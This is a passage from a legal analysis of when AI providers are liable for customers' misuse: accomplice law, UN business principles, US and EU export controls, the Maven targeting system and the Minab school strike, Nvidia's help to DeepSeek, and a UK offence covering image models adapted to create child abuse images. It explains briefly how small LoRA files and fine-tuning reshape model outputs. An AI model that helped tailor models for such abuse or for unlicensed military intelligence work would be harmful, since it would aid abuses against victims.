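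The majority added in a footnote that the complaint would probably satisfy a purpose test too because, according to the plaintiffs, Cisco had won lucrative contracts only by fitting its software and training to the campaign's illegal aims. Judge Morgan Christen thought the majority's account of complicity was careful and consistent with other courts' views, but she would have dismissed the claims against the company. To find Cisco liable, an American court would first have to find that China's ruling party had broken international law, and she feared the effect on relations between the two countries.

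The U.S. Supreme Court ended the suit on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs had sued under two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over wrongs that violate the law of nations. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" them to torture under a foreign government's authority.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that the older statute lets courts hear cases but not create new rights to sue. Only Congress can create those rights, she wrote, particularly where a lawsuit might disturb foreign policy. She left open the possibility of suits over three offences known in 1789: piracy, wrongs against ambassadors and breaches of safe conduct. She also held that "subjects" in the torture statute doesn't cover people who merely help a torturer. Only Justice Sonia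 Sotomayor dissented on that point, as White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* explains.

The justices ruled that these plaintiffs had no right to sue Cisco for complicity. They did not decide whether Cisco was complicit, and had no reason to consider what the company built or what its staff knew. Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that Cisco had not disputed before the Court that international law makes people liable for aiding the seven abuses in the complaint. An AI provider should therefore not read the ruling as permission to do what the plaintiffs described.

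### IBM in South Africa and Talisman in Sudan

Before 2026, American judges had considered several similar suits on their merits, and the results depended heavily on whether they required that the company had acted with the purpose of aiding the abuse. South Africans sued IBM for supplying the apartheid government with computers, software and support that the government used to strip black citizens of their nationality. In 2009 a trial judge in New York let that claim proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that IBM had designed the software to produce the identity documents the policy depended on. In the same ruling, she said that selling equipment to improve an arms maker's logistics was "merely doing business with a bad actor".

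That is a sensible line for AI providers too. It separates a model that schedules an army's lorries from one that assigns citizens to racial categories.

Later that year the federal appeals court in New York adopted the purpose test in a suit against Talisman, a Canadian oil company. Sudan's government had driven villagers from the land around Talisman's oilfields, and the plaintiffs said the company had helped, partly by improving roads and airstrips that the army used. The court found no evidence that Talisman had wanted the attacks. An oil company in a remote area needs roads and airstrips whether or not the army is attacking anyone, so an honest customer would also have wanted them.

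The Ninth Circuit thought *Talisman* had misread history. *Talisman* relied on a single postwar case, in which a tribunal acquitted a German banker, to show that the tribunals required purpose. In the Ninth Circuit's reading, the tribunal acquitted him because his loans didn't amount to assistance.

The IBM suit tested whether tailoring alone is enough to show purpose. In 2015 the New York appeals court accepted that IBM, on the plaintiffs' account, had developed both a machine and a program for producing identity documents, but it ended the case because the complaint didn't adequately show that IBM had the required state of mind. The judges in Cisco's case would probably have inferred purpose from similar facts. Engineers who build a custom system for an abusive ministry therefore can't be sure how a court would rule, and their emails about what the customer wanted may matter more as evidence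 than the software.

### When ordinary business becomes complicity

Hajdin calls the hard cases "neutral business assistance", meaning routine trade at market prices that nonetheless helps someone commit atrocities, such as selling standard computers to a government. He argues that the requirement of a substantial effect excludes little of this trade, because judges have treated seemingly trivial help as substantial. Many lawyers nevertheless assume that a company is safe unless it designed or intended its product as a means of committing the crime. On that assumption, a provider is no longer safe once it tailors its product.

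Hajdin would replace the assumption with a test that weighs the harm the help does against the social value of the cooperation. German judges ask what the helper knew about the customer and whether the work was still an everyday act. Suppose a provider tailors a translation model for a police force that uses it both to solve murders and to read dissidents' letters. Hajdin's approach would let a court weigh the solved murders against the reading of the letters.

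The objection to this balancing is that a court would have to weigh one person's torture against other people's convenience, and the provider would have to guess the result in advance. Balancing is more workable when the uses can be separated. If the provider could have supplied homicide detectives without giving the political police an account, the social value of helping the detectives does not excuse helping the political police. A model that only ranks religious believers has no social value to weigh against the harm.

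### Where victims and prosecutors can still go

*Cisco* closed foreign victims' main route to an American civil court. White & Case also expects settlements to fall in value, which matters because plaintiffs in these cases rarely won at trial but sometimes negotiated large payments. The ruling concerned two federal statutes, so it doesn't bar a wrongful death suit under state law, though the plaintiff would face arguments that the suit was filed too late and that an American court shouldn't judge events abroad.

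American prosecutors kept their existing powers. Federal law makes torture abroad a crime if the offender is American or is found in the United States. Prosecutors have seldom used this law, and to convict a supplier they would have to satisfy the purpose rule.

European prosecutors have been more active. French judges have spent years investigating two makers of surveillance systems. Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's Libya a system called Eagle for intercepting internet traffic, and former detainees say that interrogators confronted them with their own messages. Nexa, a related company, sold a later system to Egypt. In 2021 the judges charged both companies and several executives with complicity in torture, and in Nexa's case also in forced disappearances. In November 2022 a Paris appeal court upheld the charges against Amesys but reduced Nexa to an "assisted witness", a status that lets judges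 question possible suspects without charging them. Both companies have denied wrongdoing.

The Syrian subsidiary of the cement company Lafarge paid ISIS and other armed groups to keep a factory running during the civil war. In 2021, France's highest court held in the Lafarge case that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must know that others are committing or about to commit them, but needn't approve of the crimes or belong to the group committing them. It also held that a business motive was no defence. In January 2024, the court let the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity against Lafarge stand. That investigation is separate from the trial for financing terrorism that opened in Paris in November 2025. In the United States, Lafarge pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist groups and agreed to pay about $778 million.

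An engineer who knowingly tailors a model to a torturer's needs would face a serious risk of criminal liability under the French ruling, even if her employer charged the usual price. Her risk of being prosecuted in practice depends on where the company has offices, where she travels and whether investigators can get the records. Export rules may also forbid helping a foreign military-intelligence agency without a licence, and enforcing them doesn't require proof of torture.

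### Linked to the harm, or contributing to it

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also cover conduct that is unlikely to be prosecuted. They aren't binding law, but many companies have promised to follow them. They distinguish companies that cause a harm, contribute to it, or are linked to it only through a customer or supplier. A linked company should use whatever influence it has to reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. A company that contributes should also stop its own part in the harm and help to put it right, for instance by compensating victims.

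If the interior ministry's police used standard chatbot accounts to draft arrest reports, the provider would normally be linked to the abuse, but by training a model to find believers, it contributes to the abuse. A provider can also move from being linked to contributing without doing any new engineering. The UN's human rights office has advised that a bank that knows of a client's abuses and does nothing about them may over time be seen as facilitating them, and the same reasoning applies to a provider that keeps a ministry's model running.

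This approach has two advantages over criminal law. It covers abuses that aren't international crimes, such as the journalist's two nights in jail, and it gives companies guidance while the facts are still uncertain. Its clear weakness is that companies face no criminal punishment for ignoring it.

### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

Governments often get a model through another company, which makes it harder to establish what the model's builder knew. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir, an American data company, supplies to the U.S. military to combine intelligence and help choose targets. Maven was running Claude, a model built by Anthropic, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first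 24 hours.

A strike on a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iran has accused the United States of using Palantir's and Anthropic's AI in its campaign (International Business Times, *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the strike in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not published them as of late November.

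The known details of the Pentagon's investigation into the strike on an Iranian primary school come from officials who spoke to the American press. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster CCTV, summarises their account. According to that account, American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Some staff at the command running the war had expected Maven to flag outdated information about targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

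Claude's role is even less clear. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. He called the strike terrible but said the use didn't violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up.

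Based on these reports, it is doubtful that there was a crime in which either company could be an accomplice. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent to hit them, and the staff seem to have believed that the school was a military site. This conclusion could change if the findings showed that somebody knew it was a school, or consciously ignored a serious risk that it was. Some courts have accepted recklessness for this crime, though the Rome Statute refers to intentional attacks. Coco discusses a hypothetical general who deploys an autonomous weapon despite earlier mistakes, after which it destroys a school, and notes that the required state of mind ranges from intent to recklessness depending on the applicable law.

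Amodei's point about the human decision doesn't settle whether a provider is complicit, because Tesch's customers also made the final decision and the court still convicted him. Human involvement matters because, Coco argues, if a machine chose and struck a target without anyone intending the result, there might be no principal and so no accomplice.

The chain of companies would matter much more if the customer were committing crimes on purpose. Suppose the interior ministry had bought its system from a software firm that used another company's model. The software firm's engineers would have seen the column marked "religion" and discussed with the police what to do about false matches. The model's builder might know only that a government somewhere was using its model to analyse text. Under either the knowledge or purpose standard, the software firm would risk being found complicit, and the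 builder probably would not.

Ignorance is a weaker defence for the builder if it helped fit the model to the ministry's system, or if reporters later name the ministry and describe the torture. A builder that still hosts the model can then ask the software firm what the system does, and cut off access if it contributes to the abuse. If the builder strongly suspects the truth and arranges not to be told, it resembles the fryer maker that withheld information from its own lawyer. But a military customer may have legitimate reasons to keep its uses secret, so the builder can't always find out by asking.

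Providers can propose safeguards and learn from how customers respond. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent harm to civilians, so they don't get them. An engineer integrating a model into a targeting system could propose a feature that compares each target's entry with recent satellite pictures and warns the user when they disagree. Using it would make a strike on another school less likely. If the customer refuses it without a good reason, the provider has reason to doubt the customer's concern for civilians before anyone is hurt.

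## Export controls, where knowledge of the end use is enough

An American provider that tailors a model for a Chinese military-intelligence unit without a licence breaks the Export Administration Regulations as soon as its engineers start work, even if the unit never hurts anyone and the engineers don't want it to. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these regulations, which cover goods, software and technical know-how that leave the United States and, in a few areas, work that Americans do for foreigners. A provider's purpose hardly matters under them, but what it knew about the use of its work matters a great deal.

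### What exporters are taken to know

The regulations have their own definition of knowledge, in section 772.1 of BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. The plainest kind is positive knowledge that a circumstance exists, which an engineer has if the contract names an army's intelligence bureau as the customer. The definition also covers a circumstance that is substantially certain to occur, so it is no defence that the bureau hadn't yet received the model when she did the work.

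The definition also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur. Unlike the Model Penal Code's similar rule, it covers future events and has no exemption for a person who actually believes otherwise. An engineer who thinks a trading company is 90% likely to pass the model to military intelligence next year knows this under the export rules, although in ordinary speech she only expects it.

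BIS and the courts can infer this awareness from conscious disregard of known facts, as when a sales manager notices that the customer's address is an army base and files the email without mentioning it. They can also infer it from wilful avoidance of facts, as when he tells his staff not to look up the address. The fryer case required deliberate avoidance as well as awareness, but under section 772.1 awareness is enough, and avoidance is only evidence of it.

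The definition treats "reason to know" as another way of saying "know", and the test is awareness. A provider whose staff honestly suspected nothing therefore seems to be outside it, even if they were careless and had reason to know in the everyday sense. The provider would have to persuade officials that its staff suspected nothing, which is hard if any sensible firm would have been suspicious.

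### Work for weapons makers and military intelligence

Section 744.6 of the US export regulations, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR), forbids a US person to "support" certain activities without a licence. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American engineer at a London company therefore needs a licence to provide such support even if her British colleagues don't.

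| What the customer does | Where the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Designs, makes, runs or repairs nuclear explosives | Everywhere except a list of countries that are mostly American allies |
| Does the same with missiles, including drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Cuba and the countries on a missile-control list, such as China, Iran and Pakistan |
| Does the same with chemical or biological weapons | Everywhere |
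| Builds or runs a whole plant for certain chemical-weapon ingredients | Everywhere outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on such chemicals |
| Belongs to military intelligence, or does certain work for it | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea |

Military intelligence here means the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of the armed forces or a national guard. The interior ministry that tortures believers isn't on the list, because its police are not soldiers. A navy's intelligence branch in one of the listed countries is covered even if it only wants a model to translate weather reports. In 2024 BIS proposed extending export controls to foreign police and security services, but section 744.6 didn't include them as of August 2026. (Sanctions may still forbid the work.)

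Most of the definition of "support" concerns moving goods between foreign countries. Its last part covers tailoring, because it includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed activity. That part can apply even if no controlled item moves. For example, the engineers could use a computer in San Francisco to fine-tune a model that anybody can download, and the customer could use the result through a web browser.

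This matters because ordinary export controls often don't cover hosted software. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long held that it isn't an export when foreigners use software on an American server, provided they can't download it or receive its code or controlled technology. BIS took the same view of rented computing power in advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014. A provider that hosts a tailored model may therefore export nothing and still need a licence for its engineers' work.

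The phrase "know may assist" sets two levels of probability. The engineer must be aware of a high probability that the customer is, for example, a military-intelligence unit, but her help only has to be of a kind that may be useful. She could need a licence even if she thought the model had a one in five chance of ever working properly. She can also break section 744.6 with work that the customer throws away, whereas an accomplice is liable only if somebody commits or attempts the crime.

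BIS refuses a licence for help with the listed weapons if the help would contribute materially to them. For help with military intelligence, it presumes refusal. Section 744.6 does not apply where the State, Energy or Treasury Department requires a licence or forbids the work. A BIS licence doesn't authorise anything forbidden by other laws, including criminal statutes, so it would not by itself protect a provider accused of complicity in torture.

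### Whether fine-tuning counts as training

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) explains how these rules apply to AI. BIS had concluded that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help weapons programmes and military intelligence in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo and in Macau. The statement lists three activities that may need a licence, two of which involve hardware. One is sending chips to somebody who will use them to train models for companies from those countries, and the other is using chips already abroad for that purpose.

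Under the remaining item, which concerns services, a US person may need a licence for any work that he knows "will be used for or may assist the training of AI models" for such companies. The sentence that introduces the list limits this to cases where somebody knows that the model will serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. On that reading, the item doesn't cover an American who helps a Chinese supermarket to train a model that suggests recipes, though it would if read alone. The statement then mainly confirms that helping with training is a kind of support. It isn't a regulation, and its heading contains the words "may trigger", so a company can't be sure that BIS will always read it so narrowly.

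A footnote describes training as feeding "large quantities of data into the model while using optimization algorithms" to judge its outputs and improve its performance. Fine-tuning clearly uses such an algorithm, which compares the model's answers with the examples and adjusts its parameters to bring them closer. It is less clear whether fine-tuning uses "large quantities" of data. Suppose a provider fine-tunes a model on 10,000 letters of 300 words each, or 3 million words. The base model may have learned from 10 trillion words, more than three million times as many. If "large" means large by the standard of base models, hardly any fine-tuning is training. But this job is training if "large" means more than a person could read in a month at work, because 3 million words would take about 200 hours to read.

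The purpose of the controls supports the wider reading. The earlier experiments with ten harmful examples showed that very little data can change a model's behaviour drastically, so the quantity is a poor guide to what a military customer gains. A company can fairly answer that BIS could have left the quantity out if it didn't matter. Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm scores the model's own attempts, fits the footnote better, because a model may produce millions of attempts from a few hundred tasks. Connecting a model to a database or rewriting its instructions doesn't change its parameters, so it isn't training on any reading.

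Section 744.6 covers any service and doesn't mention training, so integration work for a Chinese military-intelligence bureau needs a licence whatever the footnote's definition means. The definition matters when the customer is a commercial AI developer and the intelligence officers are further down the supply chain. The provider may then be helping only with training, and its lawyers have to decide whether BIS meant to cover that work.

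### Red flags and notices

Exporters needn't investigate every customer. Under the "Know Your Customer" guidance attached to the regulations, a firm may rely on what the customer tells it unless it sees a red flag. Examples in the guidance include a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, a buyer who turns down routine installation or training, and an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. For a provider that tailors models, an example of such an order would be a fishing company's request for a model that classifies warships in satellite pictures.

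The firm must then ask questions. If the answers settle its doubts, it can go ahead. If they don't, it should drop the deal or apply for a licence. A single warning sign is enough to trigger the duty to ask, even though one sign seldom makes misuse highly probable. If the firm carries on without asking and the customer turns out to be an army, BIS can use its failure to ask as evidence of conscious disregard.

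BIS keeps adding to its list of red flags. A December 2024 rule on chips introduced eight, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The May 2025 statement refers to separate guidance with further warning signs for AI training.

The guidance also forbids exporters to "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would normally reach them, for instance by having sales staff ask customers not to mention who will use the product. Such a policy gives no protection and usually leads to a heavier penalty. The rule would apply to a provider whose standard contract barred customers from telling its engineers who the users were. It would not apply to a contract that kept patients' records from the engineers, since they would still know they were working for a hospital.

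BIS can also notify a provider that a particular job needs a licence because it could involve support for a listed activity. The provider then needs the licence whatever it thinks of the customer. An official can give this notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. A provider that has received no notice must still comply with the general ban.

BIS has collectively notified all US persons that they need a licence for certain work on advanced chip-making in China. For some equipment, they need one whatever the end use. BIS also told them what checks it expects, including reading public information, considering what the item can do and getting statements from the customer about its use.

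A less formal request from officials can also change what a supplier knows. In May 2025 American investigators asked Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, for records of its sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that they suspected of diverting chips to restricted countries. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). The request did not prove that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and officials were still investigating the company in November 2026. But after such a request, a supplier can hardly claim to be unaware that its chips might be diverted.

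### Civil fines and criminal wilfulness

BIS can fine a company that ships listed goods without a licence even if the company made an honest mistake. For services under section 744.6, it has to prove that the US person knew the help might benefit a listed activity, but not that the person knew about the ban. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil fine can be twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of more than $300,000, whichever is larger. BIS can also stop a company from exporting at all, which for some firms is worse than a fine.

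For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. American courts have generally taken this to mean that he knew his conduct was unlawful, though he needn't have known which regulation he was breaking. J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma. He let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, use restricted data after the university's export officer had warned him. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the parallel law on military technology, and the judge sentenced him to four years. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to show he knew he was acting illegally, but not that he knew the data were on the official list of munitions.

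Wilfulness is therefore different from purpose. Suppose an engineer knows that her customer is Russian military intelligence. If she has never heard that such work needs a licence, she has broken the regulations but probably committed no crime. If her company's lawyer has explained the rule and she finishes the job anyway, even while hoping the model will fail, she faces up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as for wire fraud.

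### Weights, chips and rented computers in 2026

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was meant to control certain advanced models directly by requiring a licence for their unpublished weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but the entry for model weights stayed in the regulations. BIS's list of definitions still referred to the entry in August 2026, and a new rule removed the entry on 19 November 2026.

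A provider can now send a tailored model abroad without a licence for the weights themselves, but it must still check who will receive them and for what use. If the work is a service to military intelligence, the provider is not exempt just because anybody could freely download the base model. Section 744.6 excludes published information in its provisions on chip-making, but expressly provides that this exclusion does not narrow the general ban on support.

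In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case review. This opened the way for Nvidia's H200, a chip more powerful than any it could previously sell there. The conditions include limiting shipments to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. The sale must not fall under any ban on end users or end uses, and the buyer must vet its own customers rigorously so that barred parties can't use the chips remotely.

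Ordinarily the government must show that an exporter knew of a forbidden use. These certifications require the exporter to state that there is none, and an exporter that signs without checking takes a risk. A provider whose engineers tailor a model on the buyer's chips may also learn whether the buyer keeps its promise, since the engineers can often see who logs in.

The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Its stated aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the controls on shipping chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country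 or Macau. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that what matters is what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. If a data centre starts serving such companies later, that change of use is a transfer, and whoever makes the change needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, so they can no longer just wait for a red flag.

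The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 760 H200s counted across linked data centres. Fine-tuning a model for one customer normally takes far fewer chips, so a tailoring job would seldom reach the threshold by itself. But the rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a company, which may be wide enough to include a provider that runs tailored models for many Chinese customers. The rule doesn't license the engineers' work, which section 744.6 still covers.

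### Nvidia and DeepSeek

The best-documented example of American engineers helping a foreign AI developer became public in January 2026. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, had surprised the industry a year earlier with models that rivalled American ones and took much less computing power to train. John Moolenaar (2026), the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's documents showed how much it had helped DeepSeek.

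According to the letter, Nvidia's technical staff helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency through what Nvidia's records called an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Training DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.788 million hours of chip time, according to an internal report, the equivalent of 2,000 chips running for 58 days. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and sold there until the United States restricted them in 2023. Nvidia also proposed offering DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for businesses, according to both the letter and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

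Nvidia's continuing engineering support was a form of tailoring, and it helped a Chinese company train AI models. Whether it needed a licence depends on what Nvidia's staff knew about military intelligence. The documents cover 2024, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a version of a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Moolenaar himself wrote that DeepSeek then looked like a civilian laboratory, that it was on no American blacklist and that there was no public sign it was a military contractor. His letter quotes no message in which anyone at Nvidia expected the army to use DeepSeek's models.

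An engineer who gave the same help later would have known more.

| When | What became public | What the engineer would then have known |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing linking DeepSeek to the army | No military use |
| March and April 2025 | Reports of DeepSeek models in military hospitals and mobilisation offices, and a House report on its ties to a Chinese military company | Some military use, though hospitals are not intelligence units |
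| May 2025 | The BIS statement on AI training | That helping to train such models could need a licence |
| October 2025 | A think-tank report citing procurement records, with tests of DeepSeek-based tools in command and intelligence work | A strong red flag, and perhaps a high probability |
| January 2026 | Moolenaar's letter about Nvidia's help | That Congress regarded the help itself as a danger |

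In 2024, Nvidia's engineers don't appear on this record to have had even the knowledge that export controls require, let alone purpose, and later events can't change what they knew then. A company that began or continued such work after October 2025 without asking who would use the result would be in a different position. Engineers who knew that a customer's chips had been smuggled would raise a separate problem, because the regulations also forbid a company to proceed with a transaction when it knows that a violation has occurred.

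Nvidia replied that China has more than enough of its own chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for that military to depend on American technology. That reply is about whether the military needs Nvidia's chips, and doesn't answer Moolenaar's point that Nvidia's engineers improved a model the military then used.

Moolenaar argued more broadly that nobody can tell a commercial Chinese customer from a military one, because the Chinese government deliberately merges civilian and military development and can compel companies to cooperate with its intelligence services. He wanted strict enforcement of the H200 certifications even if it stopped the sales altogether. If he is right about China, Congress or BIS has a good reason to require a licence for every Chinese customer, but his argument is weak evidence that Nvidia knew something about DeepSeek in particular.

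American officials have been slow to name DeepSeek as a military supplier. Han reports in *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to China military-linked firms* that nine Republican lawmakers urged the Pentagon to put it on a list of companies linked to the Chinese military. In June 2026 a panel of several agencies had approved putting it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can't receive American goods or technology without a licence. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. If DeepSeek had been listed, American suppliers would have needed a licence regardless of what they knew about how it would use their products.

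### Why a licence justifies a lower threshold

Many people who would hesitate to call an indifferent seller an accomplice accept export controls that punish him for what he knew. One reason is that an exporter with doubts can ask the government. A provider unsure about a foreign customer can apply for a licence or request an advisory opinion, and the government, which has intelligence agencies, then assesses the customer. A shopkeeper who thinks his customer may be a burglar has to decide alone whether to sell him a ladder, and if he guesses wrong he either loses an honest sale or risks a trial.

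The provider in the earlier example turned down a $30,000 contract because of a 17% chance that the customer was malicious. Suppose that the customer is foreign and that applying to BIS costs $10,000 in lawyers' fees and delay. If BIS clears every honest customer and stops the others, the provider can expect 83% of $30,000, or $24,900, less the $10,000, which leaves $14,900. It will apply, and most of the honest customers will get their models. If BIS clears fewer than about 40% of the honest customers, applying costs more than it brings in, and the provider will refuse the contract again. The argument for a lower threshold therefore depends on the agency's ability to answer quickly and accurately.

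The consequences of a breach also differ, because a provider that breaks a licensing rule is guilty of breaking that rule, not of the killing its customer later commits. For the listed activities, waiting for proof of harm would be reckless, because by then someone may have released a nerve agent.

The breadth of "may assist or benefit" is harder to defend. The phrase covers an American who repairs the holiday-booking chatbot of a Chinese naval intelligence office, which may be tolerable, since few Americans need to do such work. Read literally, it also covers an American who improves the training of an open model at an American company. It is highly probable that some intelligence officers in Beijing will download the finished model, so he knows that his work may benefit them and needs a licence to do his job. Nobody enforces the rule like that, and the only sensible reading requires knowledge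 of a more definite link to a listed user. The text doesn't include that requirement, so engineers have to rely on the agency's good sense.

Companies can also complain that the agency changes its position. The November rule narrows the opinions that data centres had relied on for years when renting out computing power. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

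American courts are fairly tolerant of such vagueness in business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, a 1982 case about a town's licensing ordinance, the Supreme Court noted that a firm may be able to clear up a rule's meaning by asking officials. It also accepted that vagueness matters less when penalties are civil, and that requiring a guilty state of mind can reduce the unfairness. These points help BIS when it fines a company. A junior engineer facing prison has a stronger complaint, though much of it disappears because prosecutors must prove that she knew she was acting illegally.

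### The European "aware" test and defence services

Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which controls goods and software with both civilian and military uses, an exporter must notify its national authority if it is "aware" that an unlisted item is intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The authority then decides whether the exporter needs a licence. According to the European Commission's guidance on surveillance exports, "aware" means positive knowledge, so the mere possibility of misuse isn't enough, but the Commission also expects exporters to make enquiries. This threshold is higher than the American one, but an exporter that meets it only has to notify the authority and wait for its decision.

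European law covers more uses. The same duty to notify applies when an exporter finds, through its own checks, that a surveillance tool is intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the provider that trained the interior ministry's model were in Munich, and the model counted as a covert surveillance tool, the provider would have to report the sale before delivery. The separate European controls on technical assistance are narrower than section 744.6, because they generally apply to help with items already on the control list.

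American providers with military customers also need to check the State Department's arms regulations, which require approval for a "defense service". This includes helping foreigners to design, make, operate or use items on the official munitions list. Whether approval is needed depends on the type of work, regardless of what the provider suspects. An engineer who tailors a model to the French army's missile-guidance system needs it, even though France is an ally and she has good reason to expect the army to act lawfully.

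## Laws that ban tools made or adapted for crime

Some laws punish people for making or supplying a tool for crime even if nobody uses it. Prosecutors don't have to prove what the customer did, and the supplier is liable as a principal rather than an accomplice. Defining the tool is difficult because a model that can do serious harm usually has many harmless uses too.

### Models adapted to make child abuse images

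Making AI-generated abuse images of children was already a crime in Britain, but a model trained to produce them was legal, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

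Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images, or for "facilitating the creation of" them. Possessing, supplying or offering such a thing is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years, and directors who consent to their company's offence are guilty too. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so a provider that hosts a tailored model could commit the offence without giving the customer a file.

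The word "facilitating" matters because many adapted models are only add-on files. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and stores what training adds in a small separate file. The file cannot generate images by itself, but loading it alongside the base model changes the images that model produces.

Someone who possesses or supplies one of these tools has a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A careless supplier can therefore be guilty, which is much stricter than any rule on accomplices. People who make or adapt the tool don't have this defence. The Act doesn't specify whether "for use" refers to the maker's own purpose or to the use an outsider would expect. Suppose a provider fine-tunes an image model for a publisher of adult pornography, and the finished model will also produce abuse images on request.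 The provider is not guilty if the test is its own purpose, but may be if the test is what an outsider would expect. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and describes its targets as offenders who optimise models for abuse images. That favours the test of the maker's own purpose, though a factsheet doesn't bind a court.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 was still not in force in late August.

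### How common adapted image models are

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study, provides the best count of models that imitate real people. It covers every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times, an average of roughly 430 downloads each. Four in five were LoRA files. Some descriptions reported training on as few as 20 pictures, and one online tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a good home computer.

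The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of every kind. They judged that 2,083 of these variants imitated real people, and 96% of those imitated women.

For ethical reasons, the study didn't generate any images, so it can't show how many of the models people used for sexual pictures. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags off. One uploader uploaded 975 models. All the uploaders together received about $1,500 in tips, so a law that required a financial stake in the users' conduct would not apply to nearly any of them.

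Civitai's ban at the time applied to the pictures that advertised a model, not to what the model could make. The site did report blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. In May 2025, after the study's data ended, it banned all models of real people because its payment processors insisted. Users moved many of the models elsewhere. In July the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of them, although Hugging Face's rules already required the consent of the people depicted.

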